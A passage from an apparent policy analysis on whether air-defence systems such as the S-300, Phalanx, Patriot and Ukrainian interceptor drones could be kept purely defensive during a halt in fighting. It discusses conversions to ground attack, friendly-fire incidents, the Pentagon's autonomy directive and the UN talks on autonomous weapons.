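Ukraine seems to have converted an even older missile. In July 2023 Russia accused it of firing S-200s, which date from the 1960s, at the bridge to Crimea and at targets inside Russia. A video from the Bryansk region showed what looked like an S-200 diving almost vertically. TWZ's *Is Ukraine Using Old S-200 SAMs In The Land-Attack Role?* noted that Ukraine had reportedly retired the system in 2013, and that hitting a target such as the bridge would have required major changes to the missile's guidance. The article left open the possibility that the S-200 had always had some ability to hit surface targets.

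An improvised conversion takes time and usually leaves evidence, because somebody has to collect old missiles, fit new guidance, test the result and train crews. Monitors with satellites and informants would have a fair chance of noticing a programme as large as Russia's. A built-in surface mode like the S-300's leaves much less to find, because the same missile, launcher and crew are used against both aircraft and surface targets. During a halt, equipment that attracts less suspicion can therefore be more dangerous. An unmodified S-300 battery could hit a town 100 km away if its crew had the town's coordinates and a loaded missile.

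One remedy is for both sides to keep such batteries far enough from the line that the other side's ground targets are out of range, so that neither could use them for a surprise attack without moving them first. The distance would be about 120 km for the older S-300 missiles and 400 km for the RM-48U. Keeping batteries 400 km back would leave the front, and many cities behind it, without the protection of the S-400. A ban on the RM-48U itself would weaken Russia's air defences very little, since crews could train against other targets, but inspectors would have to look inside the canisters to enforce it.

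Without inspections, the other side might have to judge from a launch or from wreckage. According to EMPR.media, Ukrainian warning crews have difficulty telling quickly whether an S-300 is firing at an aircraft or at the ground. Wreckage can identify the missile but not always what it was fired at. In November 2023 Ukrainian officials found pieces of a 40N6, the longest-range S-400 missile, near Zaporizhzhia, and these could have come from a shot at an aircraft. Air-defence missiles that miss fall to earth, sometimes far away, and debris from a Syrian S-200 once reached Cyprus. During a halt, a government whose missile had struck a village could claim, perhaps truthfully, that its crew had been shooting at a drone.

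The mere suspicion that air-defence missiles might be used against ground targets could be destabilising. After the alleged S-200 attacks, Russian state media reported that General Valery Gerasimov had ordered his forces to find the missiles' storage sites and launch positions and plan pre-emptive strikes on them. The other side has less reason to strike first at a battery it regards as purely defensive.

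### Why most interceptors make poor strike weapons

Armies do not routinely use air-defence missiles against ships or ground targets, partly because some interceptors can't do it usefully. The SM-3 has no explosive warhead. It destroys its target by colliding with it above most of the atmosphere, where its heat seeker detects a warm object against cold space. Neither the seeker nor the small vehicle that carries it would be of any use against a truck or a bunker. The satellite that an SM-3 hit in 2008 was also a target in space. The hardware of such missiles therefore limits the classes of target they can be used against.

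Air-defence missiles that can also hit surface targets usually have small warheads. The older S-300 missile carries about 130 kg of explosive and fragments, and reference works give between 143 and 180 kg for the 48N6 series. None has a hardened case for breaking through concrete. The SM-6 also has a smaller warhead than the Harpoon, whose warhead is in the 500-pound (227 kg) class, although the SM-6's speed adds to the damage. These missiles can wreck a radar, a parked aircraft or a ship's upper decks and kill people in the open, but they would be a poor choice against a bridge or an underground command post.

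SM-6s are also expensive, so crews don't get to fire many. Dillow reports a plan to buy 625 of them for $2.9 billion, or about $4.6 million each. *Три батареи Typhon за 4 года провели всего 5 пусков SM-6* (Давыгора, 2026) reports that the US Army's three Typhon batteries launched only five missiles in four years, counting both SM-6s and Tomahawks, and that one launch took five weeks to prepare with help from Lockheed Martin specialists. Crews may need much longer to use a mode well than the seconds it takes to select it.

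The biggest drawback of firing an air-defence missile at a ship or ground target is that it can't be used later to stop an aircraft. A destroyer that fires ten SM-6s at enemy ships has ten fewer to stop the missiles fired back at it, and reloading launch cells at sea is very difficult. Launchers are scarce as well. Ukraine hit two S-400 launchers inside Russia on the night of 1–2 December 2026, according to NV's *Ukrainian forces hit two S-400 launchers inside Russia, General Staff says* (2026). Each launcher lost weakens Russia's air defence, whichever kind of missile its crew had been firing.

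This strongly restrains a state that expects air attacks and has only modern missiles, but it has much less effect on a state with a large stock of expired ones. Russia gives up little protection when it turns a retired missile into an RM-48U, and it can benefit even if the missile carries no warhead, because Ukrainian crews can't safely ignore it. They may fire a Patriot interceptor at it, which gives an Iskander in the same attack a better chance of getting through.

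## Automatic close-range defences and the rules that exempt them

The best existing candidates for a purely defensive machine are the short-range automatic guns that navies have had since about 1980 and the small launchers that protect tanks from rockets. The guns reach about two kilometres and, in automatic mode, fire only at objects approaching them. They can therefore do much less offensive harm than an S-300 battery, which can hit a distant town.

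### From radar contact to firing

The American Phalanx is a 20 mm rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars, usually mounted on a warship. Its job is to stop missiles that the ship's other weapons have missed. In automatic mode it works like this:

1. The search radar detects an object, and the computer measures its distance, speed and course.
2. The computer discards objects that are too slow or whose course will not bring them near the ship.
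3. The tracking radar locks on to the most urgent of the remaining objects, and the gun opens fire when that object comes within range.
4. The radar also tracks the outgoing rounds, and the computer shifts the aim until they meet the object.
5. The gun stops when the object has broken up or turned away, and the system moves on to the next one.

A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, and the Phalanx gun can fire about 500 rounds in that time. A sailor can stop the gun with a hold-fire control. The crew can also select a mode in which the computer recommends firing and a person must give the order. Phalanx does not send the coded radio query that other air defences use to identify friendly aircraft, so the crew have to know whether a friendly aircraft is about to fly into its line of fire.

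Leaving the gun out of automatic mode is also dangerous. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* had not put the ship's Phalanx into automatic mode when an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a radar to the ship's missiles and guns. The crew writes rules in advance that combine an object's speed, altitude, course, distance and reply to an identification query. A rule can make the system alert the crew, recommend a shot or fire. In the most automatic mode, Aegis launches missiles at anything that matches an active rule unless somebody vetoes the shot. A master switch can block all launches.

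A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers some distance away. Its computer sorts each object into a class, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery fires at objects that meet the criteria unless the operator stops it. The Army wanted automatic mode mainly for ballistic missiles, which can arrive within a minute or two of detection.

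Active protection systems do the same job for a single vehicle. Israel's Trophy uses small radars around a tank's turret to detect incoming rockets and missiles. A computer calculates whether the threat will hit the tank, and if so, a launcher fires a burst of metal projectiles at the threat. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at an average of 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds. No operator can veto a shot in that time, so the crew can only choose whether to switch the system on.

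| | Reach | Trigger in automatic mode | Time for a person to stop a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx** | About 2 km | A fast object on course for the ship | A few seconds |
| **Aegis** | Well over 100 km with some missiles | An object that matches a rule the crew wrote | Seconds to minutes |
| **Patriot** | Up to about 160 km against aircraft, much less against ballistic missiles | An object in a class the battery may engage | Often under a minute |
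| **Trophy** | Tens of metres | A projectile that will hit the vehicle | None |

### What short reach achieves

Phalanx and Trophy nearly pass Jervis's test of keeping the other side out without being able to enter its territory. Trophy can't harm an enemy who isn't shooting at the tank, except by injuring infantry standing beside it. The US Army has used a land version of Phalanx since 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds over its bases in Iraq and elsewhere. Its shells self-destruct in the air if they miss, so that they don't fall on the base or the town around it. This version could not hit anything across the border from a base 50 kilometres inside its own country.

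Keeping such weapons in place may also save money. Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that defensive autonomous weapons are likely to be cheaper than offensive ones, because they do not have to move and engineers can design them for a battlefield they know. He also thinks that unreliable machines may favour the defender, who has more control over the surroundings. This is convincing for a gun pointed at open sea, where few fast objects other than missiles fly low towards a warship, but less so for a battery under a busy air route.

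Aegis and Patriot are weaker candidates for exemption. Their missiles reach far beyond the ship or base they protect, and some of the Standard missiles that Aegis ships carry can also hit other ships. Only the crew's rules limit these systems to local defence, and the crew can rewrite those rules in minutes.

Phalanx can also be used offensively. A version introduced in 1999 added an infrared camera and a surface mode, in which a sailor selects a target such as a small boat and fires at it. The Navy wanted this for protection against suicide boats and other fast craft, but the gun can't distinguish an attacking boat from a fishing boat, and in this mode it doesn't need an incoming object to trigger it. A crew can switch modes in seconds. This is the same kind of conversion as in the SM-6 or the S-300, but it matters much less because the gun's range is still only a few kilometres, so a ship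 would have to sail close to its target and would be seen approaching.

A more serious limit is that these defences can help an attacker. Kallenborn points out that close-in guns and active protection, though tactically defensive, may support a strategic offensive by protecting an invading force from the defender's fire. Trophy became well known in Gaza in 2014, when it protected Israeli tanks during a ground operation. Each interception was narrowly defensive, but tanks that can survive anti-tank missiles can also go further into enemy territory. A destroyer's Phalanx likewise protects the ship while it launches Tomahawks.

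No setting on Trophy would remove this effect without exposing the crew. A halt could leave Trophy on and restrict the tank, for example by forbidding the tank to come within 10 kilometres of the line. Observers can see where a tank is, and they need to know little else because Trophy has such a short reach.

### When the incoming object was an aircraft

A rule that lets a weapon fire only at incoming attacks also depends on a person or program correctly classifying an object as an attack. Two well-documented misclassifications involved the Aegis and Patriot systems.

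On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf and had followed them into Iranian waters. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain then authorised two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

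The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis equipment had worked. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors in the control room reported that it was descending towards them, and one associated it with a military code that probably came from another aircraft. The investigators blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. They also recommended better displays, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

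A person decided to fire at Flight 655, and the system was not in automatic mode, although people sometimes cite the case as a warning about automatic weapons. A software rule that allowed firing only at descending aircraft would have prevented the shot. The same rule would have let through an attacker that released a missile in level flight, so a commander might have been reluctant to use it. Human supervisors can introduce errors that are absent from the data, especially when they are already in a battle.

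The airliner was in a civilian air corridor, and it was approaching a defended point only because the *Vincennes* had moved there. If a defence is triggered by objects approaching a ship, other people's aircraft near the ship will look like threats wherever it goes. A short range limits the harm. The missiles hit the Airbus about 15 kilometres away, far beyond the range of a Phalanx.

The Patriot failures happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado bomber returning to its base and killed both men aboard. The British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria for that class were broad because the Army had based them on such missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked its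 full communications equipment, so its crew had little information from other units. The crew believed a missile was heading for their radar, and they had less than a minute to respond.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a cockpit warning that a radar was targeting him, and he fired a missile at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that a defensive system can provoke an attack without firing.

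On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the launchers fired once they were ready. The crew still had the formal power to stop the shot but did not realise they needed to use it.

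The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures had been largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions. The board also credited Patriot with intercepting nine ballistic missiles in the same war.

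The imbalance between missiles and aircraft would be worse during a halt in the fighting. Suppose a battery's software correctly identifies every ballistic missile but mistakes one aircraft flight in 10,000 for a missile. If the enemy fires ten missiles while friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights, the battery will have ten correct alarms and about four false ones. If the enemy then stops firing, the next 40,000 flights will still produce about four false alarms, each of which could lead the battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Settings that were reasonable in the war would be reckless in a halt, even though the weapon and its error rate had not changed. A commander could reduce the danger by requiring a person to approve each shot at an aircraft and allowing automatic fire only at objects on a clearly ballistic path, though this would somewhat weaken protection against a surprise air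 attack.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The United States already treats some defensive autonomous weapons differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from both reviews, but the exemption does not authorise anyone to fire them. They still need testing and a legal review, and their design must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

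To qualify, a weapon must be "operator-supervised", which the directive defines as designed to let the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Phalanx fits this definition if a few seconds are enough for the operator to intervene. Trophy fits only if switching it off after a bad shot counts as ending the engagement in time. The Patriot that killed White also had operators. The definition concerns what the design allows, so it can't guarantee that a tired crew will understand what the weapon is about to do. According to a July 2026 article in Just Security, people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" with neighbouring terms such as "semi-autonomous", and this could lead to dangerous oversights.

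The weapon may select and engage only "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. The original 2012 directive worded this as a ban on selecting humans as targets. Both wordings rule out a sentry gun that shoots at intruders on foot, but they do not protect people inside equipment, since aircraft, trucks and ships are all materiel. Materiel would also include most of the targets in an armoured offensive.

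The phrase "local defense" limits reach but doesn't give a distance. The 2012 text covered the defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms. The 2023 text added "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the installation it protects. This makes technical sense because a launcher on a nearby hill may have a better shot than one inside the base. But "local" now describes what is protected more than where the weapon is, and since a network can be large, the two could be far apart.

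The exempt weapon must also "intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". An attack is time-critical if it comes too fast for a person to decide on each shot, and a saturation attack has too many incoming objects for people to handle. This is the best phrase in the exemption because it requires an attack to be under way, so a strike on a launcher that might fire tomorrow would not qualify. The directive does not set a threshold in seconds or in number of incoming objects. As drones become cheaper and missiles faster, the exemption will cover more attacks even if its wording stays the same.

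Under the last condition, the weapon must protect either an installation with people in it or a platform with people on board. "Static" applies only to the installations, so the defences of a warship off an enemy coast or a tank driving into an enemy town remain exempt. In 1932 the exemption for anti-aircraft incendiary shells had the same gap.

A separate clause, added in 2023, exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. It keeps the limit to materiel targets but drops both "local defense" and the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Taken literally, it would cover a gun that protects a robot vehicle by shooting at any equipment that threatens it, whether or not the attack is time-critical. Breaking Defense reported Kallenborn's view that the clause would ease the way for armed robots. The usual justification for automatic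 fire, that people will die if the weapon waits for an order, is hard to apply to a vehicle with nobody inside.

The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, and officials have to document that intention before development and again before fielding. To prevent a later change of purpose, the directive forbids senior commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. This internal defensive-only rule probably works well in peacetime, when breaking it could damage a programme manager's career. But in an urgent military need the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Converting an exempt weapon to offensive use could then take only as long as a software change and one signature, and a foreign government would see neither. The directive also excludes mines, although they select their victims with less human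 supervision than a Phalanx does.

Critics and supporters agree that the 2023 revision changed little. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revision an inadequate response to the weapons' dangers. Officials and experts told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development.

The 2023 text is probably still in force, but its replacement is overdue. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September. In mid-August the renamed Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the text of 25 January 2023 with no amendments, and no replacement has been confirmed since. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is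 Up For Debate* links the argument over the update to the Pentagon's use of AI in its operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has made it harder for officials to hold back defensive weapons. In a memo of 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Drones over American bases are a real problem, and the memo does not amend the directive, but it gives officials a reason to keep quiet if they doubt that a new weapon is purely defensive.

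### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross would apply the same rules to these weapons whether or not they are defensive. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, it recommended limits on their targets, the duration and area of their operation, and the situations in which forces may use them. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

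A Phalanx at sea could meet these conditions quite easily. It fires at missiles for a few seconds at a time, within about two kilometres, usually with no civilians nearby. A Patriot in automatic mode under a civilian air route would have more trouble meeting them, which seems appropriate given the events of 1988 and 2003. Both would count as local defence under the American exemption.

However, the Red Cross conditions are meant to protect civilians and others whom the law of war protects, and they do not separate attack from defence. An autonomous drone searching empty desert for enemy tanks during an invasion could meet them just as a Phalanx does. Limits on time and area would still be useful in a halt, because engineers can program them and outsiders can, up to a point, check them. The parties would also have to require that the weapon fire only in response to an incoming attack.

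Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years, under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2025 the negotiators' working draft defined an autonomous weapon by its function, much as the American directive does, so the definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode. The draft proposed limits on targets, duration and area similar to those of the Red Cross, and it contained no general exemption for defence.

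Some states prefer to define autonomous weapons in a way that excludes existing defences. Under China's 2018 proposal, a weapon would count only if, among other criteria, no one could stop it once it had started. A Phalanx has a hold-fire control, so it would fall outside this definition, but so would an attack drone with an off switch. American diplomats have cited Aegis and Patriot as evidence that armed forces can use autonomy lawfully, and have opposed a treaty that would stigmatise the technology. Their argument has some merit, since few governments would sign a text that required them to switch off their ships' missile defences. But conditions on use, such as those the Red Cross proposes, can meet that concern without exempting every weapon that its owner describes as defensive.

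Early on 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiation, governments agreed to begin developing international rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report carried in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Washington had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. The compromise leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that it fell far short of what many countries and humanitarian organisations had hoped for. The experts will also have to choose between conditions that apply to every autonomous weapon and an exemption for defence. If they choose an exemption,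 they will need a firmer definition of "local" than the Pentagon's and will have to decide whether the exemption still applies when the defended ship or tank is in another country's territory.

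## Interceptor drones and other counter-drone systems in Ukraine

Engineers built Phalanx to shoot down missiles and added its surface mode later. Ukraine's interceptor drones, by contrast, began as attack weapons. By early 2024 both armies were flying large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video headset, usually into a vehicle or a trench. That February, soldiers of Ukraine's 126th Territorial Defence Brigade used one to bring down a Russian fixed-wing attack drone. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops AI-powered drones to intercept Shaheds* (2026) dates the history of interceptor drones from that interception.

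By the summer, crews were regularly hunting reconnaissance drones, which fly slowly and help artillery find its targets. Crews rammed them with their own drones or set off a charge nearby, a specialist at a charity that buys drones for the army recalls in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Night FPV Drone Downs Russian ZALA Recon UAV* reports that one brigade had shot down fifty near Toretsk by early September. The pilots needed practice, but they could use the drones they already had.

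Those drones climbed too slowly to reliably catch the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* describes what Ukraine had tried before. Missiles were too expensive, and 75 Gerans attacking in succession once overwhelmed and damaged a Patriot battery, although it shot down 73 of them. Machine-gun teams on trucks worked well at first, but they required some 50,000 people, and then the Russians began flying the drones above the guns' range. Several organisations therefore began to design cheap interceptor drones.

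### The main types

| | Form | Top speed | Range | Who steers the final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sting** | Quadcopter | 315 km/h | About 25 km | Usually the pilot |
| **P1-SUN** | 3D-printed quadcopter | Over 300 km/h | 23 km | Usually the pilot |
| **Octopus** | Cylinder with four propellers at the tail | – | – | Image-recognition software |
| **Merops** | Fixed wing | 280 km/h | – | The pilot or software |
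| **LITAVR** | Quadcopter | 350 km/h | 40 km | Software, while the pilot controls speed |

Most of these figures come from manufacturers. *Guide To Ukrainian Interceptor Drones*, on the Covert Shores website, collects many of them. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets makes the Sting, and its competitor SkyFall makes the P1-SUN. The Octopus, which Britain and Ukraine developed together, was ready for mass production in early 2025, but a dispute within the Ukrainian government over intellectual property delayed it until the autumn.

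Merops is an American-backed system whose interceptor costs the US Army about $15,000. American procurement usually takes years, but Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that the Army made Merops a programme of record, with a regular place in the budget, in 142 days. At that pace, a treaty that listed permitted interceptors by name would soon be out of date.

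### From radar cue to impact

An interceptor crew usually has three or four people: a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an engineer who prepares the warhead. Radars detect a Shahed tens of kilometres away, and a regional centre that combines data from dozens of radars assigns it to a crew. A quadcopter can take off within a minute of being placed on its pad. The radar tracks both aircraft while the navigator directs the pilot, who has to find the Shahed on camera before the interceptor's battery runs out.

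The pilot then aims for the front of the Shahed, where the warhead is, to make it explode in the air. A Shahed that is only knocked off course can fall on a house and explode there. Fixed-wing interceptors take about 15 minutes to prepare and need a catapult, but they can fly for over an hour and be reused if they land. One unit flew the same polystyrene aircraft 50 times without finding a target.

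A crew commander interviewed by ArmyInform (2026) saw two advantages of interceptor drones over missiles. His crew can follow a Shahed until it has left a populated area and destroy it over open fields. They can also call the interceptor back if the target turns out to be friendly. Patriot crews might not have killed three allied airmen in 2003 if they had been able to call back their missiles.

Phalanx's automatic trigger responds only to fast objects heading for the ship, but an interceptor drone has no such trigger. Its pilot chooses where to fly, and most interceptors cannot check whether a target is approaching anything, so only the crew's orders limit them to defence.

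### How much is autonomous

Ukraine's interceptor drones were less autonomous than the publicity suggests, at least until this summer. In a Military Times interview that C4ISRNET carried in March 2026, a commander in Lazar's Group, one of the most successful interceptor units, said that "our pilots mostly operate manually" and that the AI features sometimes fail. The Octopus and LITAVR have terminal guidance, which means that software steers the last part of the flight once the pilot has locked on to a target.

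In April Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who had taken a P1-SUN course, called push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality" in *Interceptor Training and Employment*. They argued that it would need superb radars, expensive cameras and temperamental software, and would cost too much for a disposable weapon. On 8 June Ukrainian soldiers near Kharkiv made the first confirmed combat kills with a fixed-wing interceptor from the start-up MaXon Systems. DroneXL (2026) reports that one operator presses two buttons and that each aircraft costs about $3,500. That price contradicts Bower and Martire's claim about cost, though bad weather still hampers every drone of this kind.

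Ukraine's defence ministry says that MaXon's system automates 95 per cent of an interception. The operator picks a target and gives the command, and the system flies out, identifies the Shahed and attacks, according to the ministry's *Next-generation interceptors*. razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* adds that the operator can cancel at any time before impact. The five per cent left to the operator therefore includes the choice of target, which matters most for a halt. This would probably make the weapon semi-autonomous under the American directive.

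Other makers want their interceptors to be more autonomous. The Bagnet, a smaller interceptor with a 1 kg warhead, reportedly needs no pilot after launch. In July, LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor* (2026) reported that LITAVR's manufacturer had released footage of what it called a fully autonomous interception.

Faster drones are increasing the pressure to automate. Russia now sends jet-powered Gerans, which can cut a gun team's reaction time from about a minute to six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Many interceptors are too slow to catch them. Wild Hornets and SkyFall have both built faster models, which will give a human pilot even less time to steer.

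### Output, cost and results in 2026

Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). In January 2026 President Zelensky put production at about 1,000 a day. The defence ministry said that units received over 1,500 a day in December and January, which does not quite fit Zelensky's figure unless some came from stock or from abroad.

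Interceptor drones accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv in February. Nationwide, the air force credited them with a third of all aerial targets destroyed. By July, according to Ukrainian figures, Sting crews alone were bringing down more than 2,000 Shahed-type drones a month.

The government puts the success rate of interceptor drones at over 60 per cent. In February, however, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. Both rates could be right if the official one excludes sorties on which the crew never found a target, but the lower rate is the better guide to how many interceptors a defender needs.

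Interceptor drones are still very cheap. A Sting costs about $2,500 and a Patriot missile more than $3 million, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, while a Shahed costs Russia up to $50,000. Even if a defender used four Stings to destroy one Shahed and recovered none of them, it would spend only $10,000. No government facing these attacks will agree to a halt that grounds its interceptors while the other side keeps its Shaheds.

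### Can an interceptor attack the ground?

The LITAVR is the clearest published example of an interceptor also intended for ground attack. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h* describes the drone as "designed for the destruction of aerial targets and strikes against ground targets". UNITED24 Media describes the ground role as secondary, for use "if needed", and Kyiv Post repeats the ministry's description. All three accounts come from one announcement, and none describes a strike that a crew carried out.

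This evidence is weak because it shows only what the ministry thinks the LITAVR is for, not whether anyone has used it that way or how well it would work. The commander of Lazar's Group credited strike drones with 60 to 70 per cent of confirmed hits on Russian equipment and personnel, and interceptors with most of the rest. But the equipment probably includes Russian drones, so the interceptors' share is not a reliable count of ground strikes.

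Ukrainian crews have had little reason to try striking ground targets with interceptors, so the lack of documented strikes does not show that interceptors can't make them. A strike FPV costs $300 to $400, and Ukraine built about three million of them in 2025. Few commanders would spend a $2,500 Sting on a truck when they could send six FPVs for the same money. If a halt removed strike drones from the front but left interceptors there, commanders would have more reason to use interceptors for strikes.

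There is better evidence of attack drones being converted into interceptors. The Bumblebee is an American quadcopter whose first version mainly did reconnaissance and one-way attacks. It had a limited ability to hit other drones when American forces took it to the war against Iran. According to Janes' *Special Report* (2026), within months its maker had added a swivelling camera, more sensors and automatic speed control, and soldiers were testing the second version as an interceptor for bases in the United States. None of the changes Janes lists would obviously stop it from attacking something on the ground.

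The explosive does not separate the two roles either. According to Air University, American paratroopers made their army's first drone-on-drone kill with a claymore, a mine normally set up on the ground against infantry. The P1-SUN carries up to 800 grams of explosive, several times as much as a hand grenade. That is enough to kill people in the open or wreck a car, but poorly suited to attacking an armoured vehicle or a solid building. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV* that SkyFall's newer JetKiller carries at most 500 grams.

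Some Russian interceptors may carry no explosive. One appears to spear its target in flight, and Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute suggests in the institute's *Russian drone skewers Ukrainian aircraft in mid-air* (2026) that the crew might then recover and reuse it. A drone like this could still injure someone, but it would be of little use as a bomb. An inspector could also confirm that a drone has no warhead much more easily than check its software for a line of code. If the design works as well as an explosive one, it is probably the best candidate for an interceptor that both sides could leave switched on.

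People who fly interceptors usually also know how to fly strike drones. The 30 to 40 other students on Bower and Martire's course had just finished three weeks of training on an FPV drone called the Shrike. Before the course began, everyone had to fly an obstacle course without a warm-up, and nearly half failed. In the final test, some students had to simulate a detonation over a chosen terrain feature, which tested procedure rather than aim but is closer to ground attack than anything a Phalanx operator practises. Lazar's Group flies both kinds of drone, so if a halt grounded its strike drones, many of its interceptor pilots would still have experience of attacking vehicles and troops.

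Short endurance is a more serious obstacle. A P1-SUN can fly for about 17 minutes, and it needs most of that time to reach its target and, if it misses, to return. It therefore couldn't circle over a road waiting for a truck to appear. Someone else would have to find the target first, but the many reconnaissance drones at the front can do that.

Recognition software is another obstacle to converting interceptors for attacks on ground targets, but only for interceptors that rely on it to identify targets. SkyFall trains its software on 10,000 combat videos, according to DroneXL (2026), and software trained to recognise a Shahed against the sky has not been trained to recognise a truck beside a wood. At Fort Benning in July, a Bumblebee flying at low altitude locked on to its target and then lost it. An operator told Janes that the software has difficulty finding even a drone against trees.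 Officials also reported significant improvement between the first and ninth weeks of testing, so this weakness may be short-lived. A pilot can already recognise a truck through the camera, so converting a manually flown interceptor takes almost no time.

### A worked example

A P1-SUN has a range of 23 km, so one launched from 10 km behind the front line can reach 13 km past it. That strip contains infantry, guns, supply trucks and drone crews, and reconnaissance drones and sometimes helicopters fly above it.

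The published range is not a firm limit. An aircraft flying at 300 km/h for 17 minutes covers 85 km, so the battery may not be what limits the P1-SUN to 23 km. *Ukrainian military unveil Litavr interceptor drone in action* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports that LITAVR's makers give a radius of 40 km, but that one unit reached a target 84 km away with a tailwind. Negotiators would need to allow a generous margin when using published ranges.

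| | Reach past the line | What the crew could still hit | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No restriction** | 13 km | Anything in reach | – |
| **Withdrawal by 13 km** | None | Anything in reach on their own side | About 20 minutes by road |
| **Software boundary at the line** | None, if the drone knows where it is | Anything in reach on their own side | The time to change a setting |
| **Drones as the only target class** | 13 km | Drones on either side of the line | The time to change the software |

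Withdrawal is the easiest restriction to understand, but it weakens the defence. If a crew launches a 300 km/h interceptor straight at a Shahed as it crosses the line at 180 km/h, the two meet about 4 km inside the line when the crew is 10 km back, and about 9 km inside when it is 23 km back. Each minute's delay in launching adds nearly 2 km in both cases. The difference hardly matters for a Shahed bound for Kyiv, but villages near the front would lose much of their protection. The withdrawal is also easy to reverse. The crew can drive the 13 km back in about 20 minutes and be ready to launch a few minutes later, and from a distance its vehicle may look like any other van.

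A software boundary would stop the drone at the line without moving the crew, and programmers can already write one. In September, Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* on a Swedish strike drone that chose its own target but relied on a map, drawn by a person, that defined where it could attack. The same technique could confine an interceptor to its owner's airspace, provided the pilot could not override it.

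The weakness of a software boundary is that it depends on accurate navigation. Both sides jam satellite signals, and a drone that misjudges its position by a kilometre may cross the line by accident or turn back while a Shahed flies on. The other side also can't see the boundary setting, but a boundary is still easier to monitor than most software limits, because an interceptor that comes down 5 km past the line has broken the rule whatever it was chasing.

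If drones were the only permitted target class, the trucks and infantry would be safe, at least from an interceptor that needs the software's approval before it detonates. The class would have to be "drones" rather than "aircraft", because drones can also hit crewed aircraft. On 6 August 2024 a Ukrainian FPV drone hit the tail rotor of a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter over the Kursk region, which Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, called the first recorded hit by a drone on a crewed aircraft in flight. The helicopter's crew managed to land. A cruder rule would forbid detonation below a certain height, but Shaheds sometimes fly as low as 100 metres, so a minimum high enough to give people on the ground a margin of safety could let some of them through.

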